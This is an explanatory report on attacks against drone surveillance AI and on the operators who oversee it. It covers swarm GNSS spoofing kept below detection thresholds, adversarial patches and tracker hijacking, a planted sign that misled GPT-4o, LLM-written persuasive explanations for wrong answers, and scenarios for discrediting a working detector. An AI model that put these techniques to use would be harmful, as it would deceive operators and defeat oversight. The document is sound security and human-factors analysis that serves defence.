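The flight software compares predicted and actual sensor readings, which works well for detecting attacks that make the difference between them, called the residual, jump suddenly. But if the error grows slowly, this check can go a long time without raising an alarm, according to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025).

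Groups of drones can also check one another by comparing their reported positions with the measured distances between them. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, show why this fails when an adversary shifts every drone's reported position *z* by the same amount *c*:

‖(*z*ᵢ + *c*) − (*z*ⱼ + *c*)‖ = ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖

The distances between the drones don't change, so a check based only on those distances can't detect the shift. In a simulation, one such detector raised an alarm during 1.7 per cent of the attack, below its normal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

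Detecting the shift requires an independent reference, such as a radio beacon at a known location or a camera that recognises landmarks. But references drift too. If the reference drifts at a rate γ and the attack starts at time *t*ₛ in an observation period of length *T*, the slowest shift that an ideal detector could catch is

*v* = 2γ / (1 − *t*ₛ/*T*)

With a drift of 1 centimetre per second and an attack that starts a quarter of the way through, the calculated detection limit is 2.7 centimetres per second. Noise raised the limit to about 4 centimetres per second in the simulations. An adversary who stayed just below that limit could move the whole group about 2.4 metres a minute without being detected. Using several references helps only if they fail independently. When 10 per cent of them failed together, detection fell from 100 to 17 per cent.

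Park and Yoo also tested a monitor that looked for small inconsistencies between each drone's motion sensors and its satellite position. It caught the attack in all 20 runs at every speed tested and gave a false alarm in one of ten normal runs. However, it could only report that the positions were wrong, so an operator who got this alarm would know to distrust the map but would not know where the drones really were.

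*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) instead describes software that treats no sensor as reliable in advance. It compares past readings to work out which positions and movements are plausible, then keeps the drone from doing anything unsafe. The researchers tested it on a real drone. The method preserves much of the benefit of automatic flight, but the operator can't use it to check what is on the ground, such as whether there is a truck in a wood.

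Another sensor can also be used to check the detector's output. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied how a harbour could use cameras and radar to detect uncrewed attack boats. The system raises an alarm if radar shows a boat where the camera's detector has found none. This works against a patch that hides a boat, but not against an attack boat disguised as a pleasure craft, because the detector finds the boat and labels it harmless.

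To detect disguised boats, the system checks whether each vessel's overall speed and its speed of approach to the harbour are normal for vessels with the same label. In simulated attacks where boats headed straight for the harbour at 15 to 20 knots, the check on approach speed flagged 94 to 95 per cent of the boats labelled as recreational, while the check on overall speed flagged only 12 per cent. Used together, the checks wrongly flagged 4.9 per cent of ordinary traffic and 12.3 per cent of recreational boats.

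A boat that stays below both limits gets through, but it needs about 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles. The defenders may still have only about a minute's warning if the boat turns towards the harbour late. On land, radar that detects moving vehicles could similarly reveal a truck that has no box as it drives along the road, but it would be little use against one parked under trees.

### Consistency over time

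Other software compares each picture with earlier ones. If an object labelled "person" moves at 80 kilometres an hour, the label is probably wrong. Reifschneider describes an earlier system for self-driving cars, PercepGuard, which tests whether an object's label fits the movement of the box drawn around it. The label and the movement both come from the camera, so an attack on the camera can falsify both. Xie and colleagues designed their umbrella attack to keep the two consistent. The test also can't catch a truck that the detector has never marked, because there are no earlier boxes to compare.

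For slow attacks, software can keep a running total of small errors. A common version is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ − *k*)

where *r*ₜ is the latest residual and *k* is an allowance for normal noise. Suppose every residual is 0.3 and *k* is 0.1. A simple alarm set at 0.5 would never sound, but the running total would reach 2 after ten readings. In Park and Yoo's simulations, tests of this kind caught attacks that a drifting reference had hidden from simpler ones. They can still fail if the attack starts at the same moment as the drift and grows in the same way.

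### Detectors of manipulated images

Some defences search the picture for the adversarial patch and typically blank out the suspicious area so that the object detector can work on the rest. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 94 types of patch on pictures of people. The detectors' average score for finding people, out of 100, was 31 without a defence and about 76 with each of the best three.

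The defences helped much less against patches that looked like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. Against two such attacks, none of the six defences raised the score by more than 13 points, while one raised it by 43 points against a more conventional patch. But the natural-looking patches also did less damage, leaving scores above 70 with no defence. An adversary may therefore have to choose between a strong patch and an inconspicuous one.

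Adversaries who know which defence they face can design patches to get past it. Zheng and colleagues found one defence, SAC, easy to bypass. Another, PAD, held up well, but it took about 30 seconds per picture and, in tests with printed patches, tended to mistake people for patches. If it made the same mistake with vehicles, it could hide a truck that the detector would otherwise find.

Defences also struggle with patches unlike those in their training data, as *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) stresses. Training on a wider range of patches can help, but some defences benefit more than others. Against one unfamiliar pattern, it raised SAC's score from 4 to 71 and another defence's only from 18 to 22. The tests with printed patches used distances of up to nine metres, so they provide little evidence about a truck two kilometres away. No patch detector would find a plywood decoy or a genuine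 recording, because neither contains a patch.

The defence that was best at locating patches was not the best at restoring detection, but it might still help an operator more. It could outline a strange panel on the screen for her to inspect, without hiding part of the picture or removing any of the aid's detection boxes.

### False alarms from attack detectors

Attacks are rare, so most alarms from an attack detector will probably be false. Suppose an adversary attacks two flights in 1,000, and a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks but also gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal flights. On average, it will give 1.9 true alarms and 49.9 false ones per 1,000 flights, so fewer than 4 per cent of its alarms will be real.

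If operators checked each alarm as accurately as the participants who compared the camera with the map, they would confirm about 1.5 of the real attacks and wrongly confirm 16 per cent of the false alarms, or about eight. They would recall more than five healthy drones for every one under attack. Operators who knew that attacks were rare might demand stronger evidence before recalling a drone, but then they would miss more real attacks.

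Checking the 52 alarms would also take more than four hours at 12 alerts an hour, a rate that *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses for network analysts. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that often more than 95 per cent of the alarms from network intrusion detectors are false. That many false alarms could also produce the cry-wolf effect.

When an attack detector raises no alarm, the operator may feel safer trusting unmarked ground, even though a careful adversary will have designed the attack to avoid detection. The officers who worked with the Sentinel detector had the most trouble with the attacks it missed.

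### Cues triggered by the operator's behaviour

Software can look for signs that the operator is relying too much on the drone's automation, instead of looking for an attack. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone decide or inspect a photograph themselves. The analysis covers 116 people and excludes another 78 who steered too far from the route and didn't complete enough checkpoints in time.

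The automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time until a thunderstorm cut its accuracy to 50 per cent. An on-screen indicator showed the drop. In four of the five groups, the software also gave participants a cue if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

| Cue | Chose manual, good weather | Chose manual, storm | Correct, storm |
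|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people did not significantly change their behaviour, despite the storm and the indicator. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea," worked best. It was also the only cue that led to significantly more manual inspection than no cue in direct comparisons between groups.

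The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, although the group with the written message was significantly better at telling potholes from clear road. That group's higher accuracy is about what its more frequent use of manual inspection should produce. People were right on about 86 per cent of their manual inspections during the storm. If they chose manual 63 per cent of the time and were right on half of the remaining checkpoints, they should be right on 73 per cent overall (0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50). The same calculation gives 58 per cent for the group without a cue. The study may have been too small to confirm a real gain.

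The software gave no cues in good weather, so they didn't reduce the aid's benefit then. But it could time the cues correctly only because the researchers had specified when the aid became less accurate than a person. During an attack, software that still rated the aid as 90 per cent accurate would give no cue. An attack detector could supply the missing information, but its false alarms would trigger unnecessary cues. In good weather, people were right on only about 80 per cent of their manual inspections, so each unnecessary switch to manual inspection would make them slower and less accurate.

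Okamura and Yamada tested only over-reliance. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that estimates both a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness, then warns the person if the gap is too large in either direction. Warnings against under-reliance could help operators return to an aid after an attack ends, but they would be harmful if the software overestimated the trustworthiness of an aid still under attack.

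### Explanations

An explanation might help an operator see why the aid is wrong, or persuade her that a wrong answer is right. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, found signs of both. They asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 alerts, six of them incorrect, from software that looks for cyberattacks in drones' network and flight data.

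One of three groups saw only the software's verdict. The second also had a dashboard charting the data that had influenced the verdict, and the third could ask a language model about the same evidence. Everyone answered before and after using their interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the aid's | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the aid's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
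| Kept their own answer when it was right and the aid was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, mostly because people followed the aid more often. The aid was right on 70 per cent of the alerts, so someone who always followed it would have scored almost the same as the group with the conversational assistant. People rated that assistant slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), but they almost never kept a correct answer when the aid was wrong.

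The published tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't establish that conversation was worse than the dashboard. Participants also reviewed past alerts rather than watching live video, and the assistant ran on Llama 3.1, now an old model. Even so, an interface that makes people give up nine out of ten of their correct objections would help an adversary.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people examine the evidence before they accept an answer. A drone operator might have to zoom in on the ground before reading the aid's explanation. Requiring this for every box would remove much of the aid's benefit, so it would make more sense for decisions with serious consequences.

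Explanations can be more dangerous if an adversary controls them. In *When AI Persuades*, 205 people each rated their trust in 40 answers to questions on subjects such as medicine and law. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and a language model had written persuasive explanations for them. When people said they were judging by the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones. The most persuasive explanations tended to combine a neutral tone with citations, statistics or equations.

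People who said they were relying on their own knowledge did better. Their average trust fell from 5.76 for correct answers to 4.47 for wrong ones. This suggests some protection, although 4.47 is still above the middle of the scale. Participants said they relied on their own knowledge for only about a fifth of the wrong answers. The study measured trust ratings, but not whether people acted on the answers. It also assumed that the adversary could manipulate the explanations, which would usually require access to the software. An attack on the picture could have a similar effect without that access, as when GPT-4o cited a planted sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

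### Training with staged failures

Operators may recognise an attack more easily if they have seen one in training. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a simulator in which drone pilots encounter cyberattacks during a surveillance mission and choose how to recover, weighing the quality of each solution against the time it takes. The simulator is partly meant to teach pilots to stay suitably suspicious even without an alert, but the project's summary gives no evidence that pilots did so afterwards.

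*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a way to measure such skills in network security by inserting artificial attacks into the alerts analysts receive. A surveillance unit could do something similar with recorded video by removing the aid's box from a visible truck and recording whether the operator finds the truck. The unit could then use Liu's measure of preserved performance to show how much worse she did because of the staged failure.

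*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that help should do more than shift operators' average trust. The unit should therefore also test operators while the aid works normally. Suppose an aid is wrong on 10 pictures in 1,000. Before training, an operator rejects 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 1 per cent of its correct ones. After training, she rejects 60 per cent and 3 per cent. She now catches four more of the aid's errors but wrongly rejects about 20 more correct answers. That could be worthwhile if missing a truck would have very serious consequences, but a test made up only of staged failures would not show the extra wrong rejections.

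Regular practice without the aid could help operators keep the skills that these measures depend on. The written message in the pothole experiment was useful only because people could inspect the road better than the failing software could. An operator who can no longer find trucks by herself would gain little from being told to look. If operators practise on recorded video, they still have the aid on real missions, and an instructor can show them the trucks they missed. None of these experiments tested whether regular unaided practice makes operators better at catching attacks.

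## What follows for the security of automated aerial surveillance?

An attack that fools a drone's software can still fail if the operator notices the mistake, and many laws and policies depend on operators to catch such mistakes. The experiments with unreliable aids suggest that they often won't. The consequences of operators' mistakes depend on who is flying the drone and why.

### Who uses these drones

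Some US police departments already use drones that follow a person automatically, according to Xie and colleagues. Military.com's *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) adds that local and federal agencies use such drones for surveillance, including tracking people who cross the border illegally.

Companies also want to inspect infrastructure with drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. Badgi's *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) says a proposed US rule could make such flights routine for inspection and emergency response. A pilot who can see the drone might notice it descending towards someone with an umbrella, but an operator 30 kilometres away has to rely on what the screen shows.

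In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring US military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

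Public data on how many drones one person oversees seem to be scarce. US civil rules normally let a pilot fly only one small drone at a time, though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive that limit. A police pilot with one video feed has more time to check the software than the students who supervised four drones in Lin's simulation. If more agencies let one person supervise several drones, experiments like Lin's will apply better to police work.

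### Two ways to gain through the operator

An adversary can benefit if an operator keeps relying on corrupted automation or stops relying on automation that works. Suppose smugglers want to drive a truck across a border where one officer supervises four drones, each watching ten kilometres of track. Software draws a box around every vehicle and person it detects, and the officer sends a patrol car to check anything suspicious.

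An adversary might put a patterned panel on a truck's roof so that the drone's detector draws no box around it. The officer monitoring the video is busy with other feeds and assumes that a road without boxes is empty. The patrol therefore stays where it is, and the truck gets through.

The smugglers also have a guide on foot, whom one of the drones is already following. If an accomplice makes the tracker switch to a nearby shepherd, as *Banshee* did with other targets in tests, the officer will see a steady tracking box and may send the patrol to detain the shepherd while the guide walks on. Or the guide could open a patterned umbrella, as in *FlyTrap*, and draw the drone within range of a net, and the officer would lose both the drone and the guide. Xie and colleagues point out that captors could reverse-engineer the drone, which could help the smugglers design a better panel.

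The smugglers could make the officer abandon a reliable detector by spending a week putting out old clothes stuffed with straw. The detector marks the dummies as people, and the patrol keeps driving out and finding only straw. By the weekend, the officer has hidden the detection boxes. The smugglers then drive down the track in an ordinary truck that the detector would have marked.

Without boxes, the officer looks at each feed for 15 seconds in every minute. If the truck is in the open for 20 seconds, her chance of looking at the right feed during that time is (15 + 20)/60, or 58 per cent. If she spots the truck on 70 per cent of those occasions, her chance of finding it is 41 per cent. A detector that finds 95 per cent of trucks in the open would have more than doubled that chance.

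Smugglers could also make an operator suspect that one of her drones is under attack and call it home. If the drone needs 20 minutes to fly home, 30 for an inspection and 20 to fly back out, ten kilometres of track go unwatched for 70 minutes, and the smugglers don't have to deceive any software during that time.

Discrediting the aid is technically easier than hiding from it. A patterned panel has to work at the moment the truck passes, from whatever angle the drone sees it, and the outdoor evidence for such panels is weak. Straw figures only have to look like people, and the smugglers can keep trying. But they can't be sure how the officer will react, and she might search more carefully or ask for a second patrol. Attacks led airline pilots to switch off or give up a system in 38 per cent of cases, which means many people keep using a system even when it isn't working properly.

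Some adversaries may want the system to target the wrong person. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded autonomous weapons into harming civilians or friendly troops. An ally might then restrict US access to its bases or airspace. In the border scenario, someone who wanted to embarrass the border force might redirect the tracker to the shepherd just to get him arrested.

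### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve its decisions or make the final decision. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people resist bad advice in a simulated drone war.

Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol had marked it, heard or read a robot's opinion, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they were right. The robot described itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

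| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a university press release, summarises this as a fall in accuracy from about 70 per cent to about 50. That fall describes only the rounds in which the robot disagreed, about half of the total. When the robot agreed, people nearly always kept their answer. Over all rounds, accuracy would have fallen to about 63 per cent in the laboratory and 53 per cent online.

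The participants had some sense of when they were right, but not enough to protect them. The laboratory figures imply that when the robot disagreed, they gave up about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. The online figures are harder to interpret. Holbrook and colleagues report that online participants were also less likely to give up correct answers than wrong ones, but if so, at least 45 per cent of the final answers should have been correct, rather than 41.3 per cent.

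The robot was persuasive even when it didn't seem human. When one online version gave its verdict only in a text box, much as a detector might, people changed their answer in 65.1 per cent of disagreements. With the most humanlike version, the figure was only slightly higher, at 67.9 per cent.

The experiments are a harsh test of human judgment because participants had to rely on memory, while a drone operator can zoom in on the scene. Participants who kept their answer had been more confident in it beforehand (66 per cent on average, against 49 for those who changed), so a clearer view might help people resist bad advice. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not copy military procedures, and they recommend testing experts. Since the advice was random from the start, the experiments don't show what happens when a reliable aid suddenly fails.

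Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the software's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Committing to an answer first is evidently not enough, because their participants did that and still usually changed their minds when the software disagreed. Also having to write down what they had seen might have helped them resist, but nobody tested this.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that operators have information the software lacks. The border officer may know that a bridge is closed, that farmers are harvesting, or that a patrol passed five minutes ago and saw nobody. In the airliner experiment, some pilots recognised false collision warnings because air traffic control couldn't see the other aircraft. Holbrook's participants had no such information, so their results don't refute this argument.

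Context can protect the officer only if it reaches her through a channel the adversary hasn't corrupted. She also needs time to use it, the authority to act on it and some reason to consult it in that case. The pessimistic view applies best when the picture is ambiguous, the officer is short of time and nobody tells her afterwards whether she was right.

If the software flags a straw figure, the officer can send a patrol to look, but if it misses a hidden truck, nothing prompts her to check. Human review is therefore a reasonable safeguard against many false alarms, as long as there aren't too many to check, but a weak one against missed detections.

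### When the data are wrong without an attack

Over-reliance can also do great harm when nobody has interfered with a sensor. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. US forces used Palantir's Maven system to help strike targets in the war. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

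These reports do not allege an attack on any sensor, so Minab is not evidence that such attacks work. If the intelligence was out of date, even a detector that resisted every adversarial patch would not correct an old record of a building's use. Showing the date of each record and requiring someone to check old ones before a strike would address that problem, but not adversarial patches.

The two problems can look alike to an operator, because in both the software shows her something plausible but false. A new observation from an independent source could expose either one. Investigators still need to tell them apart, because an agency that wrongly blames an attack will spend money on the wrong defences and may excuse its own careless checking.

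### What the rules required in December 2026

None of the main rules in the United States or the European Union seems to expressly require anyone to test operators while their system is under attack.

Part 108, the FAA's proposed framework for routine civil drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still unfinished in early December 2026. The FAA had proposed it in August 2025. A White House office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026, and the legal deadline was 7 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Much of the dispute concerns collisions. In some circumstances, the proposal would make crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to drones. Congress's auditors have also found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Solving that problem would not show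 whether an operator could recognise false video.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and for training in what a system can and can't do. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines among the possible causes of failure. DefenseScoop (2023) adds that it calls for protection against tampering and for technology that staff can audit.

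A thorough test under this directive might well show an operator a decoy, but the directive doesn't specifically tell testers to measure whether the operator keeps relying on a corrupted aid or stops using one that works. Because the directive applies to weapon systems, an unarmed drone that only marks trucks also appears to fall outside it, even if someone later uses its pictures to choose a target.

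The directive may also have changed, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for revising the definitions rather than replacing them. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI and for training staff in AI's limitations. It treats adversarial attacks as incidents that agencies must prepare for, but does not call for testing operators during such attacks.

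Gallego worried that a quick update would weaken the existing safeguards, and asked how the department would balance speed against the risk of manipulation. A Senate defence bill would have put some of the directive's testing rules into law and required the military to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also have required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks without defining them.

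The European Union's AI Act covers operators and attacks in separate articles. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let people oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behavior and override the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes.

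A manufacturer could test its detector against adversarial patches without an operator, then show that an operator can override the detector when it is working normally. Those tests would address each article separately but wouldn't show whether the operator notices a patch.

The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that detects or identifies people in border control, but a detector that marks only trucks may fall outside that list. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately, though the law can exempt police and border agencies. Even where the rule applies, a second person helps little if both see the same substituted footage.

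Under the original timetable, Articles 14 and 15 were to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 December 2027. Agencies need to check whether the delay applies to them before relying on either date.

Regulators could close the gap by requiring the joint tests of people and software that Fan and colleagues propose, both during attacks and in normal operation.

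### Who may hide from a drone?

The umbrella that helps a smuggler escape a border patrol could also help a woman whose former partner is following her with a consumer drone. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both uses and suggest that a victim who captured a stalker's drone could use its flight logs to identify the pilot and show what he had been doing.

People who want such methods to be available can argue that a victim needs protection before the police or a court can act, while those who want restrictions can point out that a fugitive gains just as much and that bringing down a police drone could injure someone below. Neither argument depends on how the pattern works, because it has the same effect on the tracker whoever holds the umbrella and for whatever reason.

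Pulling a drone closer is a risky way for a stalking victim to defend herself. *FlyTrap* made two light drones crash into the umbrella in most of their trials, and Xie and colleagues also mention criminals who fit drones with explosives or weapons. A pattern that made the tracker lose its target would be safer for her, although the pilot could select her again. US law treats drones as aircraft, so a victim who deliberately destroys one may be committing a crime even if its pilot is stalking her.

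If the manufacturer repaired the flaw, police and stalkers would benefit equally, because both may fly the same model. That isn't a good reason to leave the flaw in place. It would be strange to make stalking victims depend on a printed pattern that may not work on the drone above them, since only one of the researchers' umbrellas worked on the commercial models. But the repair would take a possible defence away from victims, and manufacturers and police could offer them other help.

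Police could trace a stalker through Remote ID, a US system in which drones broadcast their identity and position. However, Sharifi and colleagues call Remote ID highly insecure, so a determined stalker might falsify the broadcast.

Whether hiding is justified also depends on who is watching and with what authority. A person avoiding an unlawful search has a much better justification than one fleeing a lawful arrest. Someone who simply dislikes police drones over a public square falls between the two, and no technical test can settle whether that person is justified in hiding.

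### Telling manufacturers and operators

Xie and colleagues told the affected manufacturers about the flaw before publishing. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings, but declined to comment on the uses described because it doesn't make its products for military purposes. In the reply Military.com quoted, DJI did not say whether it had fixed the flaw.

Advance warning, which normally gives a manufacturer time to write a patch, may not be enough for a tracker that has learned its behaviour from images. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or mathematically guaranteed defence designed for this kind of tracker. They consider one existing defence, which cleans each image in repeated steps, too slow for a drone in flight. In the meantime, a manufacturer could set a minimum following distance and enforce it with a sensor other than the camera.

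The researchers have also put code online. This lets manufacturers and other researchers reproduce the attack and test fixes, but it reduces the skill an adversary needs. If the researchers published the method without ready-to-print patterns, an adversary would still need some of that skill, but the results would be harder to check.

Police departments and other users also need to be warned that if the tracking box shrinks onto part of an umbrella while the drone speeds up, the operator should stop the automatic following at once. They can act on that advice before any repair exists.

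### What the log should keep

After a missed truck or a wrongful arrest, investigators will want to know whether the cause was an attack, a fault, old data or a careless operator. They can't work that out from a log that contains only the detection boxes shown on the screen.

| What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Video from the camera and video from the operator's screen | Whether someone changed the picture on the way |
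| All detector scores, including those below the threshold | Whether an object's score dropped suddenly |
| Software version and threshold | Whether the same software fails again on the same video |
| Position, motion and camera-mount readings | Whether the picture disagreed with other sensors |
| Source and date of maps and stored images | Whether the information was out of date |
| Alerts, zooms, overrides and switch-offs, with times | What the operator could have known and what she did |

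The low scores are especially useful. If a truck in plain view falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when its roof panel comes into sight, that suggests a patch. A log that discards everything below the threshold would show no truck after the drop. Keeping the scores also takes little storage. A hundred candidate boxes per frame, at 20 bytes each and 30 frames per second, would add about 0.2 gigabytes an hour to the 2.25 gigabytes that video takes up at five megabits per second.

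The drone should send its records to the ground during the flight, because anyone who captures the drone also gets whatever is stored on board. It can also send a digital fingerprint of each piece of video, so that investigators can detect later changes. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the original video was true, since a video replaced before the drone computed the fingerprint would also pass the check.

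Keeping this much video also means keeping images of many people who have done nothing wrong. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires users to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Saving only the video around each alert could help protect privacy, but it would delete the evidence of every truck the detector missed. An agency would do better to keep all the video for a few weeks and the scores for longer, with strict limits on who can watch the recordings.
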